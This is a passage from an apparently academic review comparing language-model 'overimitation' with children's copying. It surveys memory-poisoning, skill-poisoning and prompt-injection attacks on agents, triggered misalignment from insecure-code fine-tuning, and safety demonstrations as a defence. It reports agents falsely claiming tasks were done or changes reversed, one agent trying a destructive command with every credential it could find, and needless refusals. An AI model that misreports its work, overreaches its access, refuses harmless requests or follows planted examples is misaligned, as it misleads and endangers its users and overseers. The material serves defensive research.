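The no-attack column works like a no-demonstration control. In the case with the highest attack success, the agent used the rule almost every time even without the attack, so the planted runs could hardly have increased its use. They may have made the agent rely on the rule more, since Zhang and colleagues note that an agent can apply a rule without letting it decide the answer. Copying increased most clearly on paraphrases with AutoSkill, from 3.3% to 44.3%, although the attack succeeded least often there.

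More examples strengthened the effect. With Trace2Skill, the attack success rate on paraphrases rose from 23.5% for five runs to 73.5% for ten and 95.7% for fifteen. This fits the idea that each example adds evidence for a behaviour.

However, the runs alone were not enough. Removing the notes that credited the step raised AutoSkill's accuracy on sentence inference from 24% to 96%, about the same as without an attack. The attack therefore depends partly on persuading the model that writes the skill. An agent may also follow the finished skill because it is a written procedure and reads as guidance.

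Other memory attacks clearly rely on the agent obeying an instruction. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) planted a single instruction in a tool result and tracked it through five memory systems. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna carried out the instruction in at least one later session in 14.5% to 45.7% of runs, depending on the system. After another model improved the planted text, the range rose to 30.1% to 71.0%. The systems usually stored the text, but in four of the five, agents acted on the original version in only about a quarter of the sessions in which the memory returned it.

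When an agent carries out a planted instruction, its memory may save a record of that session, so later sessions can retrieve both the instruction and a demonstration of the agent following it. In one system, Letta, the share of poisoned retrievals that included later copies rose from 23% to 54% with the improved text. Yang and colleagues suggest that several copies can make the instruction look like an established precedent. They did not test whether agents copied the record or read the instruction again.

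Planted text can also work as false information, which an agent may believe without copying an action or following an attacker's instruction. In *Hidden in Memory* (2026), the most effective planted memories resembled useful background, such as a user's preference. When the memory system retrieved them for a related task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 used them in 60% of agent tests and Gemini 3.1 in 89%.

### Checking what goes into memory

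One defence is to filter out suspicious examples before the agent learns from them. Zhang and colleagues first tried two earlier attacks that displayed the unwanted behaviour more openly. AutoSkill and Trace2Skill rejected 24 of 36 attempts, kept part of the behaviour in nine and learned all of it in three. But one of these attacks, which Trace2Skill had rejected all nine times, succeeded 93.6% of the time on paraphrases in the main comparison. Zhang and colleagues do not explain the difference, so the rejection rate may depend heavily on the set-up.

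Srivastava and He propose a provenance check, in which the agent signs each run it has completed and verified, and ignores unsigned records. They did not test it, but it should stop an outsider from inserting invented successes unless they can trick the agent into signing them.

Signatures would not stop the attack by Zhang and colleagues, because the runs are genuine. *MemForm* (2026) distinguishes fabricating an agent's experiences from choosing which ones it keeps or changing their order. Signatures address only fabrication. In one *MemForm* case, merging two support tickets is correct when the account and order numbers match, but the agent could learn to merge tickets without checking the numbers. Lin and colleagues tested notes on when a skill applies, which address this problem more directly. The notes reduced attack success on AgentDojo, a prompt-injection benchmark, by 4.6%.

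Detecting attacks from an agent's activity log has worked poorly. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (Leong, 2026) tested a detector that raises an alarm when an agent retrieves something from memory and then sends a message. Harmless work often follows the same sequence, and the detector flagged between 24.7% and 57.6% of harmless runs. If 10 of 1,000 runs were attacks and the detector caught them all, it would also flag about 245 of the 990 harmless runs, even at the lower false-alarm rate. Only about 4% of its alarms would be real. The detector also misses the retrieval when the software adds memories to the context without logging the step.

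### Commands and examples on web pages

Anyone who can publish a page, post a review or send an email may be able to place text in an agent's context. Most attacks that use such text issue a command. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) classifies prompt injections by how the text gets a model to comply, and none of its six classes is defined by imitation. It groups long series of invented exchanges with fake system messages, as attacks that disguise the source of the text.

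Injected commands usually fail against recent models, but attackers can make many attempts. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a public competition with 271,588 attempts against 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could read the earlier conversation before writing their attack, which a real attacker usually can't, but in most scenarios they also had to make the agent hide what it had done, which made success harder.

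Planted examples on web pages have received less attention. *Poisoned Playbooks* (2026) studied agents that search for accounts of how others solved computer-security problems. False accounts misled agents most often when they concerned things the agents could not easily check, such as how outside software behaves. These accounts demonstrate a solution instead of giving the agent instructions. But a reasonable reader might also follow a plausible account, so the attack exploits trust in the account as well as imitation.

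*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) comes close to comparing the two kinds of attack. Injected commands alone succeeded 0% to 2% of the time in all but one model, where they succeeded 26% of the time. They succeeded far more often when accompanied by forged reasoning written to sound like the model's own. But the forged reasoning supported the same command, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of imitation.

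None of these studies compares a harmful action planted as a command with the same action planted as an example. A direct test would use the same agent and the same web page, with the action as an order in one version and as part of several successful past runs in another. It would also need a control version with neither the order nor the past runs. *Semantic Overlays* (2026) recommends this control for injection benchmarks in general, because a benchmark can record a successful attack even when there was no injection.

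The comparison would show whether current defences cover both kinds of attack. *SecPO* (2026) defines an injection as successful if the model completes the task in the injected instruction, and describes training that teaches models to follow instructions only from the trusted prompt. A planted example without an instruction falls outside that definition. The training might still make models less likely to copy from untrusted text, but a test that contains only commands can't show whether it does.

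Separating instructions from data is especially difficult for agents with skill memories, because they are supposed to follow stored procedures. *Semantic Overlays* tested a method that marks untrusted text inside the model. In every attack that got through, a developer had told the model to use the text as instructions, for example by following the steps in a document. Skill memories depend on the same permission to treat text as instructions. Dash and colleagues found that existing prompt-injection defences do not cover memory poisoning.

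Labeling untrusted text as a tool result can also have unintended effects. *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs* (2026) suggests that models sometimes give tool results too much authority because tools are usually a reliable source of facts in training. Telling a model to distrust the text helped in some cases.

Separation training can also make a model treat its user's requests as data. *Heads of Security* (2026) describes a model trained this way that was first asked to suggest a title for a video. When the user then asked about the differences between two programming languages, the model suggested video titles about them. The paper's explanation is that the model treated the new question as material for the first task. The model could also have been repeating the pattern of its earlier reply, which is a known tendency.

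### Bad examples in the training data

Text planted in a document can eventually change a model's weights. *Self-Study Reconsidered* (2026) examined models that write questions and answers about documents for later training. The models often obeyed instructions hidden in the documents, and the distorted answers remained in the training data, where they can serve as bad examples for another model.

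Once the examples have changed the weights, deleting them from the context no longer helps. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations to test whether a few bad examples do little harm among many good ones, as developers might hope.

On standard questions, the models seemed almost unaffected. Even when 90% of the training data was insecure code, at most 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers and 2.1% of GPT-4.1's were misaligned. The researchers then asked the same questions with an instruction to answer in a format that resembled the code. With this cue, the rates were much higher:

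| Insecure code in the training data | GPT-4o, with the cue | GPT-4.1, with the cue |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| 90% | 25.0% | 43.3% |

For GPT-4o, cutting the share of insecure code from 90% to 20% hardly reduced the hidden misalignment. The models apparently learned to behave badly in contexts that looked like the bad examples. Nobody chose this trigger, unlike in a deliberate backdoor, but an attacker who can contribute training data could exploit the same effect.

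The bad and good examples can be more alike than code and conversation. Dubiński and colleagues also trained models on recipes in which only the fish dishes were dangerous. When 20% of the recipes were dangerous, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to general questions, but it gave misaligned answers 1.4% to 8.7% of the time to three sea-related versions of those questions. These rates are low, but the questions were not about recipes, so the model had learned more than to copy dangerous recipes.

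Fine-tuning on good examples afterwards did not reliably solve the problem either. Models trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful, harmless and honest replies could still pass the standard tests but give misaligned answers when the prompt contained a cue from the code. Safety tests therefore need to include prompts that resemble any suspect training data.

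## Safe behaviour taught by demonstration

Developers could use overimitation, which attackers exploit, to teach models safe behaviour. A model that copies steps it has no immediate reason to take might also copy protective steps, such as making a backup or asking the user before deleting something.

### An illustration: the agent that deletes files

The following case is invented. An agent looks after files on an office server, and its developer puts records of three past runs in its context. In these runs, users asked it to delete old logs, duplicate photos and drafts of a finished report. Each time, the agent took four steps:

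1. It listed the files that matched the request.
2. It copied them to a backup folder and counted the copies.
3. It showed the user the list and waited for a yes.
4. It deleted the originals.

Now suppose a user asks the agent to delete last year's invoices. The backup and the question aren't needed to delete them, so an agent that emulates would go straight from the first step to the last. An agent that overimitates would take all four steps. If the user had forgotten that the tax office still needs one of the invoices, the backup would preserve it, even if the agent didn't know why it made the backup.

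The backup is irrelevant to the user's immediate goal, but it helps the developer keep mistakes reversible, so copying it would be welcome here. The developer would still need a control without the demonstration, because a cautious agent might take these steps anyway. *AgentAuditor* (2025), a method for judging agents' safety, includes a case in which a user tells an agent to "delete everything" and the agent first asks for specific confirmation.

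### Early evidence from chat models

The first experiments concerned refusals. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations*, put one or two examples in the context in which the assistant refused a harmful request. They then attacked four models in two ways. One attack added a string of characters that had worked on other models, and the other had a second model keep rewriting the request. For comparison, they also tried a written reminder to be safe. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded:

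| Model | Added string: no defence | Reminder | Two refusals | Rewriting: no defence | Reminder | Two refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 60% | 39% | 4% | 59% | 50% | 48% |
| Llama-2 | 21% | 14% | 0% | 26% | 25% | 2% |
| Qwen | 35% | 32% | 21% | 43% | 34% | 12% |
| GPT-4 | 1% | 0% | 0% | 20% | 16% | 2% |

The examples worked better than the reminder in almost every case, and they added at most 2% to the computing time. They helped less when the attacker could tailor the string to a model that already had the examples in its context. In that setting, two example refusals lowered the attack's average success rate on the three open models from 65% to 40%.

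These models had already learned to refuse during training. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) worked with untuned models, which have had no post-training. They wrote three example answers in the style of a polite assistant and preceded them with a general description of such an assistant. In one example, a user wants to torture a friend over stolen money. The assistant comforts the user, explains what is wrong with the idea and suggests better ones.

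ChatGPT rated the safety of replies to 200 harmful requests on a scale from 1 to 5. The untuned Llama-2-7B scored 1.57 without examples and 4.29 with the three examples and the description. The version its developers had trained as an assistant scored 5.00. Eight examples raised the untuned model's score to 4.97, but its ratings for helpfulness and depth fell slightly.

The written description may have caused much of the safe behaviour. The larger Llama-2-70B scored 4.88 with a single example, which was about renewable energy and contained no refusal, but the description asked for harmless answers. Testing the description without any examples would have separated its effect from that of the examples.

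Lin and colleagues also found a reason why so little text might be enough. They compared the tuned and untuned versions of Llama-2-7B token by token. At 77.7% of positions, the tuned model chose the token that the untuned model ranked first. Most of the large differences were in words of style or caution, such as "However" and "sorry". The untuned model could apparently already write like a careful assistant, and the prompt made it do so.

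### Newer models and agents

Adding refusal examples to a prompt that already asks for safety has had mixed results. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested two such prompts in *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*. One gave the model a role ("You are a safe, helpful, and harmless AI assistant") and the other gave it the task of responding safely. They report that three refusal examples raised the share of safe answers by an average of 2.2 percentage points with the role prompt and lowered it by 8.7 with the task prompt.

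The contrast is weaker than it looks, because the first average leaves out Qwen3-8B's reasoning mode and the second includes it. With the reasoning mode included, the average change for the role prompt is:

(3.9 − 1.9 + 2.2 + 4.5 − 13.2) ÷ 5 = −0.9

In that mode, the role prompt alone raised the share of safe answers under attack from 52.0% to 90.8%, and adding the refusal examples lowered it to 77.6%. The study covers only small models, so larger ones may respond differently, but it shows that developers can't assume safe examples are harmless.

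The closest experiment to a demonstrated safety step in an agent is *In-Context Defense in Computer Agents* (Yang, Ci and Shou, 2025). The agents operated web pages containing fake pop-up windows, hidden form fields or distracting advertisements. In each example, the agent wrote a short risk analysis, listed anything it should ignore and only then chose an action. In examples without an attack, it noted that it had found nothing unusual and carried on. The table shows how often attacks on GPT-4o succeeded, averaged over the three versions of the form and advertisement attacks:

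| Attack | No defence | Written instruction | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake pop-ups | 58.3% | 53.8% | 5.1% |
| Hidden form fields | 42.3% | 47.2% | 10.7% |
| Advertisements | 22.8% | 11.5% | 0.0% |

Results with pop-ups were similar for Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3.5. This is good evidence that agents can learn a protective step from a few examples. It is weaker evidence that examples are better than instructions, because the instructions told the agent what to ignore, while the examples also showed it how to analyse the risks first. Telling the agent to write the same analysis would have been a fairer comparison.

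Avoiding an attack didn't always help the agent finish its work. Under the pop-up attack, it completed 41.7% of tasks without the examples and 40.3% with them. Success rates rose under the other two attacks. For the hidden fields, however, Yang and colleagues counted a step as successful if the agent declined to act, so some of that improvement came from greater caution rather than better task performance.

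*Safactory* (2026) reports a newer test in which Kimi K2.5 completed 71% of computer tasks without triggering a risk when its prompt contained skills distilled from past runs, up from 32%. These skills were summaries rather than demonstrations. The paper gives only the overall safety rate for this test, which would also rise if the agent attempted less.

Nobody appears to have tested whether agents copy demonstrated backups or requests for confirmation. Using demonstrations for this purpose is therefore still a proposal.

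### Adding the effect without the examples

Examples take up space in the context, and a model has to process them each time unless the developer stores the result. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, found that a model can sometimes do without them once it has read them. Their explanation uses the prompt "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", which a model completes with "Yellow". The method has three steps:

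1. Give the model the examples followed by an unrelated item, such as "Plum →".
2. Record the model's internal activity at the last arrow, partway through its layers. This list of numbers is the task vector.
3. Give the model only "Corn →" and replace its activity at the arrow, in the same layer, with the task vector.

Across 18 simple tasks, the models kept about 80% to 90% of their accuracy when the vector replaced the examples. Without examples or a vector, they reached only 10% to 20%. The vector could also override examples. When the examples showed how to put a verb in the past tense but the vector came from a task that added "-ing", one model added "-ing" 95% of the time.

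All these tasks had one-token answers. But a backup takes several commands, and the agent has to respond to what each one returns, so a single vector might not be enough. Researchers also don't fully understand how the vectors form. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) proposes that each vector is a weighted sum of the examples.

A related method uses steering vectors, which researchers calculate from text with and without a certain trait and then add to the model's activity while it writes:

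vector = average activity with the trait − average activity without it

new activity = old activity + α × vector

The number α sets the strength of the steering. For the file agent, a developer might compare the model's activations in runs with and without a backup, then add the difference to its activations before each deletion.

In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) tested vectors for 36 writing-style traits on two small models. Vectors for bullet points and a formal tone worked well, but those for rhyme and screenplay format were among the weakest. Many vectors had less effect on summaries and emails than on the questions used to build them. Combining several vectors weakened each trait or made the text less coherent. These traits concern style, but a safety vector would also have to work on unfamiliar tasks and alongside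 other vectors.

### Examples, instructions and vectors compared

No study has compared all three methods on the same protective step, so the following comparison draws on different tasks and models:

| | Examples | Written instructions | Vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Very good in some tests, harmful in others | Good for some rules, close to zero for others | Varies with the trait and the task |
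| Cost | Space in the context | Usually a few sentences | No space in the context, but needs access to the model's internals and careful tuning |
| Side effects | The model may copy features that nobody meant to teach | One instruction may undermine another | Text can become incoherent |

One clear advantage of instructions is that they can state exceptions. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) gives agents a prompt that requires them to quit if every available action might do harm, but not if one is definitely safe. Teaching that distinction by demonstration would take many examples.

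Instructions are unreliable because agents ignore some of them. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) reports that coding agents' failures to comply are concentrated in instructions they essentially never follow. A developer who finds that an agent obeys a few rules therefore learns little about whether it obeys the rest.

Examples may convey manner better than written descriptions do. *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025) found that they were more effective at producing a requested emotional style. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found that steering vectors increased a model's tendency to make things up by over 60 points more than prompting did, but were worse than prompting at making it act as a doctor.

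### Attackers can supply more examples

An attacker who can write in the same context as demonstrations of refusal can outnumber them with examples of compliance. Wei and colleagues tested this on Vicuna. With ten harmful examples and no defence, the attack succeeded 87% of the time. Two refusals at the start lowered this only to 56%, although they stopped nearly all attacks with a single harmful example.

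Their mathematical model suggests why defenders struggle to stay ahead. It treats the assistant as a mixture of a safe speaker and a harmful one, with a small weight λ on the harmful one. An attacker can bring the risk within ε of the harmful speaker's with this many examples:

k = (ln 2 + ln(1/λ) + ln(1/ε)) ÷ Δ

Here Δ measures how clearly each example points to one speaker. If better training makes λ ten times smaller, ln(1/λ) grows by ln 10, or about 2.3. When Δ is 0.5, an attacker can offset this with about five more examples. In real models each further example tends to have less effect, so the attacker may need more.

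Wei and colleagues suggest that a developer could put the safe examples after the rest of the conversation. This is plausible, since Dai and Patel found that the examples closest to the request had the most influence. But an agent keeps reading new pages and tool results as it works, so the developer would have to keep reinserting the examples.

### Checks that have no effect

An agent might copy the form of a safety step without its function. The file agent could write "Backup complete" without backing anything up, put the backup inside the folder it is about to delete, or ask for permission and delete the files before the user answers.

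Coding agents already make similar false claims. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) describes one that repeatedly told its user it had reversed an unauthorised change when it hadn't. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), Codex CLI reported in 11 of 36 steps that the task was complete, although under half of the hidden tests passed. These agents weren't copying demonstrations. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) notes that most of the agents' claims to have verified something remain unaudited, so nobody knows how common false ones are.

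Even a sincere check may not affect what the agent does next. *Says Block, Still Acts* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied three open models that sometimes judged that a policy forbade an action but still preferred that action to the alternatives. The researchers changed the models' internal activity to push the judgement further towards "block". This change moved the preference for the action only 1.0% to 3.6% as much as an equally large change aimed at the action itself. The models had the information that the action was forbidden, but it had little influence on their choice.

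The written verdict may matter more than the internal judgement behind it. In one of the three models, Mistral, changing the judgement strongly affected the action when it also changed the written verdict, but hardly at all when the verdict stayed the same. If agents work this way, the outcome of a demonstrated check matters. In the three file-deletion runs above, the user always said yes, so an agent might learn that the answer is always yes. A fourth run, in which the user says no and the agent stops, would at least show that the user's answer can change what the agent does.

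The order of the steps matters too. Yang and colleagues found that pop-up attacks succeeded 0.3% of the time when the agent analysed the risks before planning its action, and 5.7% of the time when it planned first. In one failure, the agent decided to click on a pop-up, then called it "atypical" in its risk analysis but justified clicking on it anyway.

But other instructions can still override an early warning. In a case from *V³AST-Bench* (2026), a user asked an agent to let anyone with a link download support files. The agent recognised that this would expose customers' data and considered pausing. *V³AST-Bench* concludes that instructions to persist with a task can override an agent's decision to stop.

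The most convincing reply to this objection is to take the decision away from the agent. *VReAct* (2026) requires a separate component to carry out each check and the controlling software to enforce the result. For the file agent, the software would block any deletion until it had found a matching backup and recorded the user's consent. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, an agent tried a destructive command with every credential it could find, including an administrator's token from a backup file, and the software blocked each attempt. With such a barrier in place, the demonstrations only have to show the agent how to meet the requirements, rather than guarantee safety.

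### Needless refusals

Models can also copy caution where it isn't needed. Wei and colleagues found no loss of performance on ordinary tasks, but their tests didn't focus on harmless questions that sound dangerous, where this problem is most likely to appear.

In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) traced many needless refusals to the stock sentence that opens a refusal, such as "I'm sorry, but I cannot". A model that had learned from such answers refused to explain how to blow up a balloon. They also put two safety examples in the context of untuned models, with either the stock sentence and a reason or the reason alone. With the reason alone, Llama-3.1-8B answered 81% of the harmless questions in one test, up from 52%. Its compliance with harmful requests rose slightly, from 4% to 6% in one test and from 3% to 6% in another.

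In fine-tuning experiments, even a friendly opening had a similar effect. When Kim and Kim put "Thank you for asking!" in front of every reason, the share of harmless questions that the model answered fell from 71% to 44%. They suggest that a fixed opening leads the model to associate alarming words with a standard response instead of basing its answer on what the user wants. In another test, they added the stock refusal only to training examples that contained the word "money", and the model became less likely to answer harmless questions about money in particular.

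A file agent could likewise learn to ask permission before every action, even opening a file, and users who get the same question all day may stop reading it. Examples of when not to ask might prevent this. Yang and colleagues included ordinary web pages among their examples for that reason. When there was no attack, one of their agents completed slightly more tasks than before and the other slightly fewer. *SHE* (2026) proposes a memory that stores prohibited actions alongside similar allowed ones.

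### Situations the examples don't show

Yang and colleagues found that pop-up attacks succeeded 58.3% of the time when the agent had no examples and 0.3% of the time when its examples closely matched the attack. When the pop-ups in the examples looked different or relied on another trick, attacks succeeded 6.4% of the time, so the agent had learned more than what one pop-up looks like. But both the examples and the tests involved pop-ups, so the result doesn't show that an agent would apply the same caution to a database or a bank transfer.

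A protective step can also be wrong for a new task. Suppose a customer asks a company to erase their personal data, and an employee gives the file agent the job. If the agent follows its three past runs, it will first copy the data to a backup folder, so the company will still have it. Notes on when a procedure applies, like those that made agents less likely to choose the wrong tool, could include this exception, but only if somebody has thought of it.

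Some safety checks are themselves dangerous. *V³AST-Bench* describes models that recognised code as untrusted but misjudged what the code could access, so their own safety checks triggered the harm. An agent that has learned to inspect files by opening them may open one that it should never open.

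## How far the comparison with children holds

Calling a model's copying "overimitation" suggests that it is doing what children do at the puzzle box. The argument for this has three premises:

1. Children copy steps that they could see are useless.
2. Language models copy such steps too.
3. The same conditions make both of them copy more or less.

The conclusion is that children and models show the same kind of behaviour.

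The evidence that children overimitate is strong, because several experiments included a comparison group that saw no demonstration. But not all children do so in all situations. Young Aka children copied almost no useless steps, and five-year-olds who first saw an efficient method performed none.

There is less evidence that models copy useless steps. Most of the experiments concerned wrong answers, broken instructions or harmful replies. Two come close to showing overimitation in the strict sense. In the community debate, models wrote meaningless markers into their rules. In Dai and Patel's study, Llama began 87% of its refusals with a demonstrated "Answer:", but Gemma rarely copied that word. Neither experiment involved an agent carrying out a useless action.

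### Condition by condition

The table compares what makes children and models copy more or less. A dash marks a condition that none of the experiments above tested, though others may have.

| Condition | Children, useless steps | Models, useless steps | Models, other copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of copying | Copy less when someone else loses by it, but kept copying when they lost races themselves | Accuracy fell under a word limit, but nobody reported the rate of copying | — |
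| Number and agreement of demonstrators | Copied half as often when one of four people left the step out | — | More examples often bring more copying, but nobody varied the number of demonstrators |
| Who demonstrates | Copied the adult who stayed in the room | — | Grok 4.1 followed its own earlier replies much more than a tool's, Gemini both about equally |
| Whether the learner can see what a step does | Copied as much with a clear box as with an opaque one | — | — |
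| Enforcement | Copy more when an adult presents the steps as a convention | Copied somewhat less when prompted to compare accepted and rejected messages | — |
| Age or model size | Copying rises with age on most boxes | — | Larger models resist some misleading patterns better, but not others |

Wynn and colleagues reject the third premise. They argue that children copy selectively and copy less when copying has a downside, whereas models copy indiscriminately. But the downside fell on the experimenter in the study of children they cite and on the newcomer itself in the debate, so these results don't show whether children and models differ.

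The results on how numbers affect copying are also hard to compare. Evans and colleagues varied how many people used each method, while the experiments with models varied how many examples were in the context, usually all from the same assistant. A learner that counts people and one that counts repetitions would both copy more as the number of examples increases.

Model size is also a poor stand-in for age. An older child has had more practice with people and objects, but a larger model may have learned from the same text as a smaller one.

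The most serious gap in the comparison is visibility, because the children, unlike the chimpanzees, copied steps they could see were useless. The third premise is mostly untested, so the argument can't yet depend on it.

### Passing on knowledge and finding things out

A learner overimitates only if it could have found out that the step it copies is useless. Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023), in *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation*, doubted that language models can find out such things. They distinguish transmission, which means passing on what others have said or done whether or not it is true, from truth-seeking, which means testing beliefs against the world and revising them. In their view, children do both, but language models only transmit, because they generalise from existing text and nothing in their training is designed to check that text against the world. They therefore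 class language models as "cultural technologies", along with writing, print and libraries.

They give overimitation as an example of transmission that conflicts with truth-seeking. It may help children learn complex actions quickly and accurately, but what they learn this way isn't based on a causal understanding that new evidence could correct. They add that children who want to learn a skill also leave out an adult's mistakes, failed attempts and inefficient actions, but leave open whether models do the same.

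If models can't work out causes, every box is opaque to them, and none of their copying counts as overimitation.

Yiu and colleagues tested their view in two ways. In the first test, people and models had to solve a problem without the usual tool, such as drawing a circle without a compass. They could choose a ruler, which people associate with compasses, a teapot with a round bottom, or a stove. In a comparison task, they chose the object that went best with the compass. The table shows how often they chose the associated object in the comparison task and the workable one in the problem:

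| | Associated object | Workable object |
|---|---|---|
| Children aged 3 to 7 | 88% | 85% |
| Adults | 85% | 96% |
| GPT-4 | 83% | 76% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 73% | 59% |
| Claude | 70% | 58% |
| FLAN-T5 | 75% | 46% |
| text-davinci-003 | 60% | 9% |

Random choice would score 33%, so text-davinci-003 evidently favored the wrong object. GPT-4 did much better. Its score differed from the children's by nine points, which is less than twice the standard error of the difference, so the gap could be due to chance.

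The second test used a blicket detector, a machine that lights up when certain objects, called blickets, are placed on it. Sometimes one blicket is enough, and sometimes it takes a combination. Four-year-olds who were free to experiment worked out which objects were blickets and made the machine light up. The models received written descriptions of the children's experiments and failed to infer the right kind of rule. This comparison favoured the children, because they could choose what to try next.

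### What later models have overtaken

Gjerde, Cheung and Lagnado (2025) wrote new tool problems that could not have been in the models' training data, such as digging a hole with a table tennis racket. GPT-4o chose correctly 85% of the time when it reasoned step by step, compared with 85.8% for human adults. A model can therefore match adults at choosing a substitute tool from a list.

Explaining why a tool works seems harder for language models than choosing one. *CreativityBench* (Qian, Ha and colleagues, 2026) gave ten models problems such as opening a sealed box with a key, which works because the key has a hard, sharp tip. The models often picked a plausible object, but performance fell by more than 60% when they also had to identify the right part or property. Some of the drop may come from errors in the database, which the researchers built with a language model's help.

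Newer models can also discover causal rules. Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026), in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, a team that includes Gopnik, let adults and models run their own tests on a machine like the blicket detector. The table shows how often each found both the right objects and the right rule:

| | Machine needs all the causes | Any one cause is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 34 of 51 | 48 of 51 |
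| GPT-5 | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| GPT-5-mini | 15 of 24 | 23 of 24 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 8 of 24 | 24 of 24 |

When all the causes were needed to make the machine work, GPT-5 averaged 10.4 tests in its successful trials, compared with 11.2 for successful adults and 8.5 for six top performers. It had no description of anyone else's experiments, so this result contradicts the claim that language models can't discover new causal structure.

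The study didn't test children, and models may still make different mistakes from them. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) describes earlier agents that reliably found rules where any one cause was enough but failed when several had to act together. Adults show a similar bias when they only watch, whereas young children readily accept that a machine needs a combination of causes.

The 2023 paper's conclusion that language models are not innovators is also out of date. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, found with Anthropic's Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct, and Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reported further checks that found no errors. Claude can't have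 just passed on a proof that nobody had. But proving a theorem doesn't involve handling an unfamiliar object to find out how it works, so the proof is little evidence about causal discovery in the physical world.

Gopnik still holds the broader view. Willison (2025) quotes a restatement of the idea that models are cultural technologies. In *What Children Can Do and AI Can't*, Gopnik (2026) argues that children have abilities AI still lacks.

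The newer results make ignorance a less likely explanation when a strong model copies a useless step. They don't rule out ignorance in the community debate, where small models did most of the rewriting.

### Similar behaviour with different causes

Even if children and models matched on every row of the first table, they might copy for different reasons. Yiu and colleagues warn that similar behaviours can have very different psychological origins. Children may copy because they want to be like the demonstrator or think that is how the task should be done. A language model has learned to continue text, and its induction heads can repeat a marker without either motive.

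Language models and children also learn differently. In *Social Learning Through Interactions with Other Agents*, Hillier, Tan and Jiang (2024) accept that predicting the next word is arguably a form of imitation, but note that a model learns to do it without a child's social surroundings. GPT-3 also learned from over 200 billion tokens, about two thousand times their estimate of what a 12-year-old has encountered.

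Wynn and colleagues suggest that their systems may have tracked what the underlying model already writes fluently more than what the community enforces, which would be quite unlike learning a norm.

This objection is strong, but it doesn't prove that overimitation always has different causes in children and models. Induction heads are a mechanism for copying, and a model could use them while also inferring what a community expects. Children also have more than one motive for overimitating, so models could share some of these motives and lack others. One model in the debate invented functions for the useless markers. These inventions resemble both a mistaken belief about causes and a mistaken belief about norms, although the model may have produced them only because its prompt asked for a rule.

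One reply is that the cause of the copying doesn't matter for steering or attacking a model. An attacker who plants examples and a developer who demonstrates making backups both need to know how often the model will copy what it is shown, and they can measure that without knowing why it copies.

The reply works for conditions similar to those already measured, but it fails when someone wants to stop the copying, because the right remedy depends on the cause:

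- If the learner misunderstands what the steps do, it needs to see the task done without the useless one. A single clean example helped GPT-3.5 when its other worked examples were cluttered.
- If the learner thinks somebody wants the step, a plain statement that nobody does may be enough. A short instruction to put safety first removed nearly all of Gemini 3 Pro's misaligned answers.
- If the learner is only continuing a pattern, a statement may not help. Hermes concluded that it should answer "USA" and then answered "EU". Removing the earlier replies from the context would be a better remedy.

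A remedy also has to act on the part of the process that causes the copying. Notes on when a stored procedure applies helped Qwen3-8B less after Lin and colleagues blocked the model's attention to those notes. A developer who knew only how often the model chose the wrong tool could not have predicted this.

### A matched experiment

To compare agents with children directly, an experimenter could give an agent the equivalent of the clear and opaque boxes. Suppose the agent has to add up a shop's monthly sales and publish the total, and its context contains records of six past runs by four other agents. In some of the runs, one of these agents ran refresh_index before adding up the figures, a command that only writes a line to a log no other program uses.

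The command does the same thing in the clear and opaque versions, but the new agent can open and read its short script only in the clear version. To check that the script makes the command's role clear, the experimenters would first show it to separate copies of the model and ask whether publishing the total depends on the command.

A control group would do both versions without any past runs. The main measure would be how much more often the agents with past runs used the command in the clear version than the control group did.

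Further conditions would vary the harm the command does. The command could do no harm, use up much of the new agent's own time limit, or delete a colleague's draft. The last two need separate tests because children seem to treat their own losses and other people's differently.

The experimenters would also vary how many of the demonstrators run the command. In one condition, all four agents would run it in every record. In another, three agents would run it once each, and the fourth would do the task three times without it. In a third, one agent would run it three times, and the other three would do the task once each without it. In the second and third conditions, the context would show each method three times, as in the study by Evans and colleagues.

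| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| The agent runs the command just as often without past runs | The command is its own habit, so this isn't imitation |
| It copies the command only in the opaque version | It copies when unsure and leaves out steps it can see are useless, as the chimpanzees did |
| It copies the command in both versions | It overimitates in the strict sense, as children do |
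| It copies less when the command is costly | It weighs the step against other goals, which a fixed habit of copying would not predict |
| It copies equally often whatever the cost | It resembles the indiscriminate copier that Wynn and colleagues describe |
| It copies three agents more than one, with equal numbers of runs | It takes account of how many others use a method |
| It copies three agents and one equally often | Counting repetitions in the text is enough to explain the effect |

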